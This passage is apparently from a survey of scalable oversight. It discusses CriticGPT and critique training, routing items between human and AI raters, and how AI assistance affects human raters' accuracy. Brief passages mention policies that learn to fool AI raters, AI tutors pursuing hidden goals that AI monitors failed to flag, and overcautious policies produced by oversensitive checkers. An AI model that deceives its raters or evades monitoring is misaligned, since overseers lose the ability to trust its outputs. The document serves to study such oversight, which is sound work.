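2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description. They rate each from 1 to 7 on whether it names the inserted bug, whether it misses other severe problems, whether it contains trivial or invented complaints, and how good it is overall.
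3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

One contractor took a function that returned a list of *n* separate empty lists and changed it to repeat a single empty list *n* times, so that adding an item to one would add it to all of them. This bug is easy to overlook, but the person who inserted it can tell at once whether a critique mentions it.

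Without an inserted bug, contractors would have to check obscure claims and look for serious problems that every critique had missed. Many ordinary answers have no serious problem, so the choice between critiques of them depends largely on style. Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique named a known bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse on both inserted and natural errors, although the judge was GPT-4 rather than a person.

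One drawback of the method is that people don't make the same mistakes as models. CriticGPT learned to leave out several types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The contractors also usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

### Complete critiques and invented errors

A critique with more claims is more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial claim. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between recall (the share of real errors that a critic finds) and precision (the share of its claims that are correct). For example, CriticGPT found the security hole in the file-opening function, but it also objected that the code opened files only for reading, calling this a possible vulnerability.

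McAleese and colleagues control the balance with a search after training. The search forces the critic to quote further passages from the answer and comment on them, producing 28 samples for each answer. It then selects the critique with the highest value of

$$R(x, y, c) + \lambda\, h(c)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$ of answer $y$ to question $x$, $h(c)$ is the number of highlighted passages, and $\lambda$ is the length modifier.

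Suppose one critique highlights two passages and has a reward of 1.0, while another highlights five and has a reward of 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the short critique. With λ = 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the long one. Even at the higher λ, a long critique full of invented problems should score lower than an equally long and more accurate one, as long as the reward model can distinguish the two. A developer can change λ without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT highlighted four passages on average.

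Nobody knows which setting produces the best training data. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect ratings and train a policy separately for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

### People, critics and teams

The researchers tested CriticGPT on programs with inserted bugs and on programs with natural errors, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed and described. Natural errors are more realistic but easier for people to find, since a person had already caught each one.

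Contractors also wrote critiques for comparison. They had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

| Errors | Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted | CriticGPT or person alone | over 80% |
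| Natural | CriticGPT or person alone | 62.8% |
| Natural | Person with CriticGPT or person alone | 60.4% |
| Natural | CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews. Contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard. Special training still mattered, since by a rough extrapolation, a model with ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times the pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search.

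ChatGPT invented the most problems, followed by CriticGPT, then teams of a contractor and CriticGPT, and finally people working alone. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's.

The way the teams worked helps explain this. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often added their own. Deleting comments removes invented bugs but doesn't find bugs the critic missed. For a given level of completeness, the teams still made fewer false claims than the critic alone did at any setting. This is a form of complementary performance, but it depends on people recognizing invented bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes fail to recognize them and make labelling mistakes as a result.

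### From better critiques to better ratings

Most of the CriticGPT results concern the critiques themselves, but a developer needs accurate ratings for training. In an experiment closer to ordinary rating, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The experiment found hundreds of errors, and most of the tasks didn't involve code, which CriticGPT had been trained on.

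Contractors reviewed only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of all the "flawless" data was seriously wrong. The critic helped both by selecting answers for review and by pointing raters to possible errors. A developer could get the first benefit without showing anyone a critique. Some raters may also have accepted unfounded complaints, and there were no golden labels to measure how often this happened.

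McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on a task with a definite right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The critic was an early model the size of GPT-4 and didn't use the search, so the result is weak evidence about what current models could do. It does show that a critic can do well on inserted bugs without measurably improving raters' ability to choose between two solutions to a hard problem.

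McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but cautioned that critics may remove some human biases while adding new ones, and that a consistent bias in the labels could make training worse.

The figures from Saunders and colleagues can illustrate the risk. If three unassisted raters each have a 27% chance of finding a hidden flaw and search independently, there is a 61% chance that at least one finds it. With critiques, each rater's chance rises to 45%. But if all three rely on the same critiques so heavily that they find the same flaws, the group's chance is also 45%, lower than the 61% without critiques. Real raters would fall between full independence and full dependence. A developer could reduce the problem by giving each rater different critiques or none.

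A very small experiment in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests this convergence can happen. Four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages differ by only half a point, but the disagreement almost vanished. The AI found nothing wrong with its critique when it assessed it, but one of the four people went back to the paper and raised the concern that the critique might be biased. The experiment can't show whether the critique hid real weaknesses and strengths or corrected some poor reviews. A detailed critique gives the rater more evidence, but its choice of issues can also steer the rater, while a short critique steers less and may omit something important.

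### From rating aid to code reviewer

OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its rating process. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI critic, trained to review software changes for the engineers who write or approve them rather than for raters. They say that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT received short pieces of code in isolation, while the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical errors and raised fewer false alarms. More information can therefore improve both recall and precision, whereas a longer critique usually improves one and worsens the other.

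Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximize

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where each $C$ is a cost. Suppose it takes an engineer 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would have cost an hour later on, a comment is worthwhile when it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the problem would have cost only 10 minutes, the chance has to be at least 75%. A good reviewer should therefore mention a possible disaster on weak evidence and keep quiet about most matters of style.

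False alarms matter less when a critic's output goes to a training algorithm instead of a person. OpenAI's automated checks on code during training are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one model for both training and human readers, partly because a policy trained with an oversensitive checker may become overcautious. A critic for human raters has to serve both uses. Its comments affect a training signal, which favours catching more errors, but false comments waste the rater's time and may carry over into the rating.

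By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors edited the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. An edit is weaker evidence than a confirmed bug, because it shows only that the author thought the comment worth acting on. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may miss the same bugs. When the researchers reduced how much the reviewer could reason, its detection of known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

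### Critics trained on checkable results

CriticGPT needed a person to rank every set of critiques in its training data. Some newer critics learn from results that a program can check. *RefCritic* (2025) trains critics of mathematical solutions with two rewards, one for correctly judging whether a solution is right and one for feedback that helps another model improve it. The second reward is relevant to the gap that Saunders and colleagues described, because a critic that detects an error but can't explain it will receive little of that reward. An explanation that helps a model revise its work may still be of little use to a person. Training on example critiques alone improved the critic but did not make its critiques thorough. After reinforcement learning, it could also locate the faulty step in a solution, although it had never received labels for individual steps.

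*Critique-RL* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, in two stages. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a critic with only 4 billion parameters, which checks whether part of an answer misreports data from a table. The small model first imitates a stronger one, then earns rewards for verdicts that match verified labels. Without the imitation stage, it produced malformed output such as repeated verdict tags. Running this kind of critic on every answer takes little compute, but training it requires verifiable errors, which are easier to obtain for tables and mathematics than for essays or advice.

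For harder cases, some researchers propose having people judge critiques instead of answers. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on Chinese university entrance questions in mathematics, using a 7-billion-parameter model that answered them better than the participants did. The model was right 46.1% of the time, people who critiqued its answers 53.1%, and people who critiqued its critiques 56.3%. Most of the ten-point gain over the model came from having people assess its answers, and the AI's critiques were associated with only the last three points.

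## Deciding whether a person or an AI rates each item

A person helped by a critic still has to judge every item. Under hybridization, where people and an AI rater work separately, the developer can reserve human ratings for items where they are likely to be better than the AI's. Developers usually do this with confidence-based routing, accepting the AI's rating when its confidence is high and asking a person otherwise.

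### The routing rule

For a judgement with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is accurate, the procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the AI rater about the item many times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
2. Take the majority answer as the AI's rating.
3. Take the share of answers that agree with the majority as the AI's confidence. With two possible answers, this is between 50% and 100%.
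4. Accept the rating if the confidence is above a threshold T. Otherwise, send the item to one or more people and use their rating.

Suppose T is 62% and the AI rater gives 33 usable answers. If 21 of them call the sentence accurate, the confidence is 64% and the AI's rating stands. If only 20 do, the confidence is 61% and people decide.

If an AI rater makes the same mistake every time it rates an item, its confidence is 100% and the item never reaches a person. This is especially dangerous when a policy has learned to fool the AI rater. A developer can catch some of these mistakes by also sending people a random sample of the items on which the AI is confident.

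### Learning to defer

Confidence-based routing is a simple version of learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to answer questions and to recognize when to leave them to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering the joint training of these two abilities in 2016. Madras and colleagues then included human experts' decisions in the loss that training minimizes. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), a "rejector" decides whether a "classifier" or the expert should answer.

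*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) allows for a cost of using each of them on top of the cost of their errors. If an error costs 1, and using the AI or the person costs $c_{\text{AI}}$ or $c_{\text{person}}$, the system should defer an item $x$ to the person when

$$P(\text{AI wrong} \mid x) + c_{\text{AI}} > P(\text{person wrong} \mid x) + c_{\text{person}}$$

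If the AI has a 40% chance of being wrong and the person a 30% chance, asking the person is worthwhile as long as the extra cost is less than a tenth of the cost of an error.

A threshold on the AI's confidence is based only on the AI's chance of being wrong, so an item goes to people whenever the AI's confidence is low, even if people know less about it. Learning to defer can also take the expert's strengths into account, but the developer needs examples with both the expert's answer and the correct one. The expert may also have information that the system lacks. For example, a doctor reading a chest X-ray may have the patient's medical records, while the AI has only the image and can't predict when the records would settle the question.

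### How much routing can gain

Routing changes the rating only on the items sent to people, so its effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the share of items sent to people, $H$ the accuracy of people on those items, and $A$ the accuracy of the AI on the same items. If $K$ is the AI's accuracy on the items it keeps, the AI alone has an overall accuracy of $(1-s)K + sA$, and routing has $(1-s)K + sH$. The difference is

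$$\text{gain} = s\,(H - A)$$

People can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result, provided they do better on the items they receive. If they do worse on those items, routing lowers accuracy. Raising the threshold helps as long as people are more accurate than the AI on the extra items they receive. The gain is usually small when the AI is confident about most items. For example, sending 10% of items to people who are 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those items raises overall accuracy by only one point.

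### A test on fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on the 1,918 Gemini sentences from their fact-checking task. The sentences came from answers that the app, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example, a user asked why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check said that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". The golden label for each sentence was the majority vote of three raters trained in fact-checking. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one rater thought needed no checking. They reviewed some of the labels themselves and found them very accurate.

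The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and then rated the sentence. The researchers sampled the model 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs with the wrong format or with quotations that didn't match the source. This left an average of about 33 usable answers per sentence, and the researchers used the share that agreed with the majority as the AI's confidence.

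In the first wave of human ratings, 475 people from the research platform Prolific checked sentences without AI help. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each person completed a short tutorial and quiz, then looked up evidence online. The analysis used at most 28 ratings from each person, which gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

A majority vote, with ties counted as "inaccurate", raised accuracy from 75.1% for individual raters to 80.6%, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the first-wave vote. If raters had made their mistakes independently, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Both figures are lower, which suggests that many raters misjudged the same sentences.

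With a threshold of 0.62, the AI kept 1,638 of the sentences and people received the other 280, or 14.6% of the total. On those 280, the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain is therefore

$$0.146 \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

which takes the overall accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. From the published figures, the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept and people on about 82%. Moving from these sentences to the ones the AI was unsure about cost the AI over 30 points of accuracy and people only about 11. Routing worked because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not as hard for people.

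The AI alone made about 236 errors, and routing removed about 30 of them. About 125 others were in sentences the AI kept, which no person would have seen, so even perfect human raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Voting also contributed to the gain. In a second wave, individual raters working without help were right on 67.3% of the same 280 sentences, so using one such rating per sentence would have gained about 1.0 point instead of 1.6. But voting required about 1,500 human ratings for the 280 sentences, compared with the roughly 10,500 it took to rate all 1,918 the same way.

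### A threshold chosen on the test data

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on the 1,918 sentences, and then reported the accuracy on those same sentences. A threshold chosen this way usually looks somewhat better than it would on new data. The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but that test treats the threshold as fixed in advance. The researchers acknowledge the lack of separate data as a key limitation.

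Two findings make it less likely that the gain was luck. Routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the result didn't depend on one exact value. In a third wave, when the raters had more practice, routing at a threshold of 0.62 reached 90.3% accuracy with new ratings from people working without AI help. However, the third wave used the same sentences and AI ratings, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

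### A test on many kinds of task

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study also directed by Jain, tested routing on a wider range of problems. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories and facts to look up. Three of the sources consisted of conversations or records of an AI assistant at work, and people had to say whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. For most of the other items, people answered a question themselves rather than rating someone else's answer.

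The AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers routed items by the average confidence stated in the answers that matched the majority, because this predicted errors better than the share of answers that agreed. They removed one source, SimpleQA Verified, because the AI got 98.3% of it right, leaving people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining items to adjust the confidence scores and choose the thresholds, then tested the result on the other 952. This split avoids the main weakness of the fact-checking study.

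The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. Using a single threshold to route each item to the AI or to people reached 69.2%. The best rules reached 69.3%, but they also used the human raters' confidence, so people had to answer an item before the rules could decide whether to use their answer.

The improvement from 68.9% to 69.3% amounts to four items, three of them from a fact-finding test called FACTS Search and one from the science questions. The researchers had calculated that they would need 1,500 items to reliably detect a gain as large as the one in the fact-checking study. They estimated that, with 952 items and a smaller gain, the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting the effect, so it can't establish whether routing helped slightly or not at all.

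A perfect rule would have used the human answer on the 8.9% of items that only people got right, and reached about 78% accuracy. The rules the researchers tried achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain, because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

### Why the two results differ

The gain formula shows where the two studies differ. For the broader study, the low-confidence items in this table are the 122 test items from a set in which the researchers put the least confident 10% of items from each source, or 20% for the logic puzzles.

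| | Fact-checking | Many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority vote, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI accuracy, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Human majority vote, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Accuracy with routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |

In the broader study, people were slightly less accurate than the AI on the 122 low-confidence items, so sending them all to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. Many of these items were hard for both people and the AI. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic problems, the AI was right 19.3% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 12.5% of the time. None of the raters had been recruited as experts in the subjects, and experts might have done much better.

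The AI's confidence also gave no useful guidance on the items about suspicious behaviour. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 50% by chance. The best confidence measure scored 81% on a sample from all eight sources, but all 39 measures scored about 50% on the suspicious-behaviour items.

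Suppose an AI rater is right on 80% of items and always reports 80% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the rater is right, but a developer can't use it to choose which items to send to people. Adjusting the scores can't fix this, because every item would still have the same score. To be useful for routing, confidence must be lower on the items the AI gets wrong.

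This failure matters because people judged some of these items better than the AI did. On a set of conversations in which an AI tutor might be pursuing a hidden goal, a majority vote of people was right 83.3% of the time and the AI was right 81.7% of the time. This was the only source of items on which people did better overall, though by just one item. A developer who sent people only the items on which the AI was unsure could miss cases of deception that people would have caught.

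On FACTS Search, the task most like DeepMind's, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This 1.6-point gain is about the same as in the fact-checking study, but it comes from only three items. On the 20 items where the AI was least confident, people were right 45% of the time and the AI 30%. This suggests that routing can work when ordinary people can look up what the AI missed, and fails when they struggle with the same items as the AI.

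The kind of question might be a better guide than confidence. On FACTS Search, all 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one lookup, while the AI did better on questions that combined several facts. The researchers suggest using the number of steps to decide who rates each question, but they noticed the pattern after seeing the answers, so it needs testing on new questions. Help from the AI could also change which items people should rate, since it can make them more accurate on some items and mislead them on others.

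### Routing preference comparisons

Many of the comparisons used to train reward models have no correct answer apart from what people prefer. For these comparisons, developers usually use routing to save human work. They want labels almost as good as if people had judged every comparison, while asking people to judge only a small share.

AI labels are less reliable for subjective comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling preferences with an existing set of trusted human labels. Labels from an AI alone matched the trusted labels on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. Labels from people working without AI tools matched on 81% and 76%, so the advantage of asking a person was about twice as large for subjective comparisons. AI labelling with human curation matched on 87% and 77%, but it requires people and AI to work on the same comparisons.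 Reward models trained on carefully verified preferences also scored much better on standard tests, although that result is about how carefully the preferences were labelled, not about whether a person or an AI should rate each item.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) presents a method that learns which preference comparisons should go to people and which to an AI, then combines the two sets of labels for training. The main difficulty is finding the AI's mistakes before anyone has checked its labels.

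*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to look for mistakes in AI labels. An AI labels every comparison, and the researchers train the reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels. A difference near zero means that the pattern doesn't clearly support either response, and a large negative difference means that the label goes against the pattern.

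Suppose the researchers treat differences larger than 2 in either direction as reliable. Without asking anyone, they keep a label with a difference of 3 and reverse one with a difference of −3. They ask people about labels with differences between −2 and 2, starting near −2, where the AI is most often wrong. They then train a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeat the process.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries. They report labels as accurate as full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Policies trained with DPO on these labels outperformed policies trained on the full set of human labels, possibly because the process leaves out or corrects inconsistent human labels.

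If the AI's labels favour longer answers, however, the reward model will learn that bias, and the biased labels will look reliable. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the most reliable-looking labels, but the sample contains less than 0.1% of the data and could easily miss a bias that affects only some comparisons.

### Using other models to find confident mistakes

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use other models to find comparisons on which the AI is confident but probably wrong. A model with 4 billion parameters predicts which of two responses a particular person would prefer, based on a description of that person. Three other models make the same prediction. If the first model gives response A a probability $p$ and the others give it an average probability $q$, the expected error is

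$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

If the first model is 90% sure that the person prefers A, but the others put the chance at 20%, the expected error is 0.65. If the first model puts the chance at 50%, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the others predict. This method would therefore ask a person about the first comparison before the second, while routing by the first model's own confidence would do the opposite.

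The researchers tested the method on simulated people, using true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest. The table gives the results for one of their main datasets. A score of 100% means every label matches the person's choice with complete certainty.

| How the 20% were chosen | Label quality |
|---|---|
| No true labels used | 81.9% |
| At random | 85.5% |
| By the AI's own uncertainty | 86.8% |
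| By the expected error | 90.4% |
| With full knowledge of the true labels | 96.8% |

Choosing the comparisons on which the AI was least certain was only slightly better than choosing at random. Ding and colleagues then trained policies with DPO and measured how well they predicted people's preferences. A policy trained entirely on true labels did better than one trained entirely on AI labels. Routing by the AI's uncertainty recovered 40% to 49% of that difference, and routing by a version of the expected error recovered 75% to 86%. Judging from the published figures, however, the whole difference was only about one to two percentage points.

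The simulated people always gave their true preference, while real raters make mistakes and change their minds. The AI labels also came from a small model. A developer with access to the three other models could use their labels instead, which might leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

Routing also affects whose preferences the policy learns. An AI may predict some people's choices well and others' badly, and a rule that maximizes average label quality may not assign enough true labels to the people the AI predicts worst. Ding and colleagues therefore let the developer give some people more weight. When they doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people, that group received more than a third of the true labels. Its label quality rose by 9 to 10 points, but average label quality across everyone fell.

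## What AI help does to a human rater's accuracy

Routing uncertain items to people helps more when they rate those items more accurately. The obvious way to help them is to show them what the AI found, but this could easily have made them less accurate in DeepMind's fact-checking study, because people working alone were already more accurate than the AI on these items.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

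AI assistance can raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate on some items. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk by a member of the DeepMind team, explains how to detect this by splitting the items according to whether the AI's own verdict is right and comparing assisted and unassisted raters on each group.

Jain and colleagues define under-reliance as assisted raters' error rate on items the AI gets right. Over-reliance is how much higher assisted raters' error rate is than unassisted raters' on items the AI gets wrong. If unassisted raters misjudge 40% of the items the AI gets wrong and assisted raters misjudge 55%, over-reliance is 15 percentage points.

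Let $c$ be the share of items on which the AI is right, $D_R$ the change in raters' accuracy on those items, and $D_W$ the change on the others. The overall effect of the assistance is

$$D = c\,D_R + (1-c)\,D_W$$

Suppose AI assistance raises a rater's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by 7 points if the AI is right on 90% of items, but falls by 2 if it is right on 60%. Routing sends people the items on which the AI is least reliable, so assistance that raises accuracy across a whole dataset may lower it on the items people receive.

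These measures can't show why a rater made a mistake. A rater may get an item wrong because they distrusted the AI or because they never read its output. A rater can also benefit from good evidence the AI found, even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### Nine kinds of help

In the second wave of DeepMind's study, one group of raters worked alone, and eight groups saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output: search results, quotations selected as evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. A ninth assisted group saw a "debate" between two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The groups averaged 72 people, shared no members and worked over the same period. Assisted raters read several warnings that the information could mislead them.

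The table shows average individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is an estimate from the other published figures.

| Help shown | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
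| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper's main chart shows unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but its statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which is consistent with the separate rates for right and wrong verdicts.

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. It raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy more when the AI was right, but seriously lowered it when the AI was wrong. Raters also relied too much on verdicts shown with only a confidence score. Verdicts alone, and reasoning without verdicts, had less clear effects when the AI was wrong.

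The evidence that quotations help raters is moderate. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and quotations had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would still be about 19%. The result is more convincing because the benefit appeared mainly where the AI was right (p = 0.009), as expected if raters were using what it had found.

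The researchers offered separate groups of raters double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus made unassisted raters somewhat more accurate on sentences the AI got wrong, but it didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unassisted raters on those sentences. Every kind of AI help made rating slower.

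### Why the best help depends on the items

On the low-confidence sentences, the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised rater accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. By the formula above, raters gain overall only if the AI is right on more than about 53% of items. It was right on 60.5%, and rater accuracy rose by 2.5 points, too small a gain to distinguish from chance.

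If the same effects held across all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts would add about 11 points to their accuracy, and showing them quoted evidence would add about 7. A developer who tested both on the full dataset might therefore choose to show verdicts, then send the easy sentences to the AI and leave raters with help that misleads them on the hard ones. The effects probably wouldn't hold exactly, but Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help beat quoted evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. Across the whole dataset, assisted raters were still less accurate than the AI.

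### How much practice contributed

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to combine quoted evidence with majority voting, so they ran a follow-up open to everyone from the earlier experiments. Individual raters with evidence were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. When these votes were used for the sentences routed to people, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in the first wave. The difference was significant (p = 0.001), but the two groups of raters differed in experience as well as in the help they received.

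A third wave tested practised raters with and without help during the same period:

| Who rated the low-confidence sentences | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Follow-up, quoted evidence | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| Third wave, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters closed half of the two-point gap without help. Their votes combined only 3.6 ratings per sentence, fewer than in the first wave, which probably lowered their score. On the low-confidence sentences, individual accuracy without help rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third. That increase was slightly larger than the gain from quoted evidence in the second wave.

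Practice therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of the 91.3%, a possibility Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The exact share is unknown because nobody in the follow-up rated without help, and its raters may have been less practised than those in the third wave. The second wave gives a fairer estimate of how much evidence helps less experienced raters. Its 6-point gain on 14.6% of the sentences would amount to about 0.9 points overall. For the practised raters, the difference was only 0.2 points and not significant.

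Showing practised raters the full output lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Perhaps they had learned to find the evidence themselves, so the AI's searches helped them little and its verdicts could still mislead them. A developer can't test assistance once and assume that it will keep working, because the right design depends on the raters' skill, which changes as they use the system.

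### Showing people two candidate answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested whether showing people two AI answers, instead of one to accept or reject, would encourage them to think more critically. GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation of each, and 46 people answered with this help. The AI's main answer was right on 46 of the 122 low-confidence items in the test set.

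| Average individual accuracy | All 122 items | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two candidate answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| AI alone | 37.7% | 100% | 0% |

The help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet DeepMind's definition because people did no worse with help than without it on the items the AI got wrong. The two candidate answers made people more accurate mostly by letting them adopt the AI's correct answers, and adopting those adds nothing to what the AI could do alone.

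Some direct evidence suggests that people followed the AI too readily. When its main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, and in 28.9% of the cases where they rejected both. But people may have rejected suggestions more often on easier questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that adopting a suggestion caused the extra errors.

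The suggestions also made voting less useful. Without help, a majority vote raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. With help, it raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%, which is one more correct item than the AI got alone. On the fact-finding questions from FACTS Search, help raised individual accuracy from 31.7% to 36.7% but lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 45% to 30%, the same as the AI's. There were only 20 such questions, but the drop is what we would expect if the same suggestion led several raters to the same wrong answer. DeepMind's raters who saw quoted evidence still gained more than 9 points from voting, perhaps because they had to draw their own conclusions.

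Suggestions worked best when they were easy to check. On questions about long stories, they gave people something specific to look for in the text. On tedious problems, such as nested logical expressions, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion. On several logic and science questions, the correct answer was listed second and most people still got it wrong.

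With the best routing rule, accuracy on the full test set was 69.3% with AI-assisted raters, the same as with unassisted raters.

### Splitting a question between people and AI

Another approach in the same study split the work of answering each question between the AI and the person. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered each one with a confidence score. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

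The table shows how often the final answer was right, compared with a majority vote of unassisted people and with the AI alone.

| Items | Number | No help | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Logic and other puzzles | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
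| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Suspicious behaviour | 17 | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 29.5% | 37.7% |

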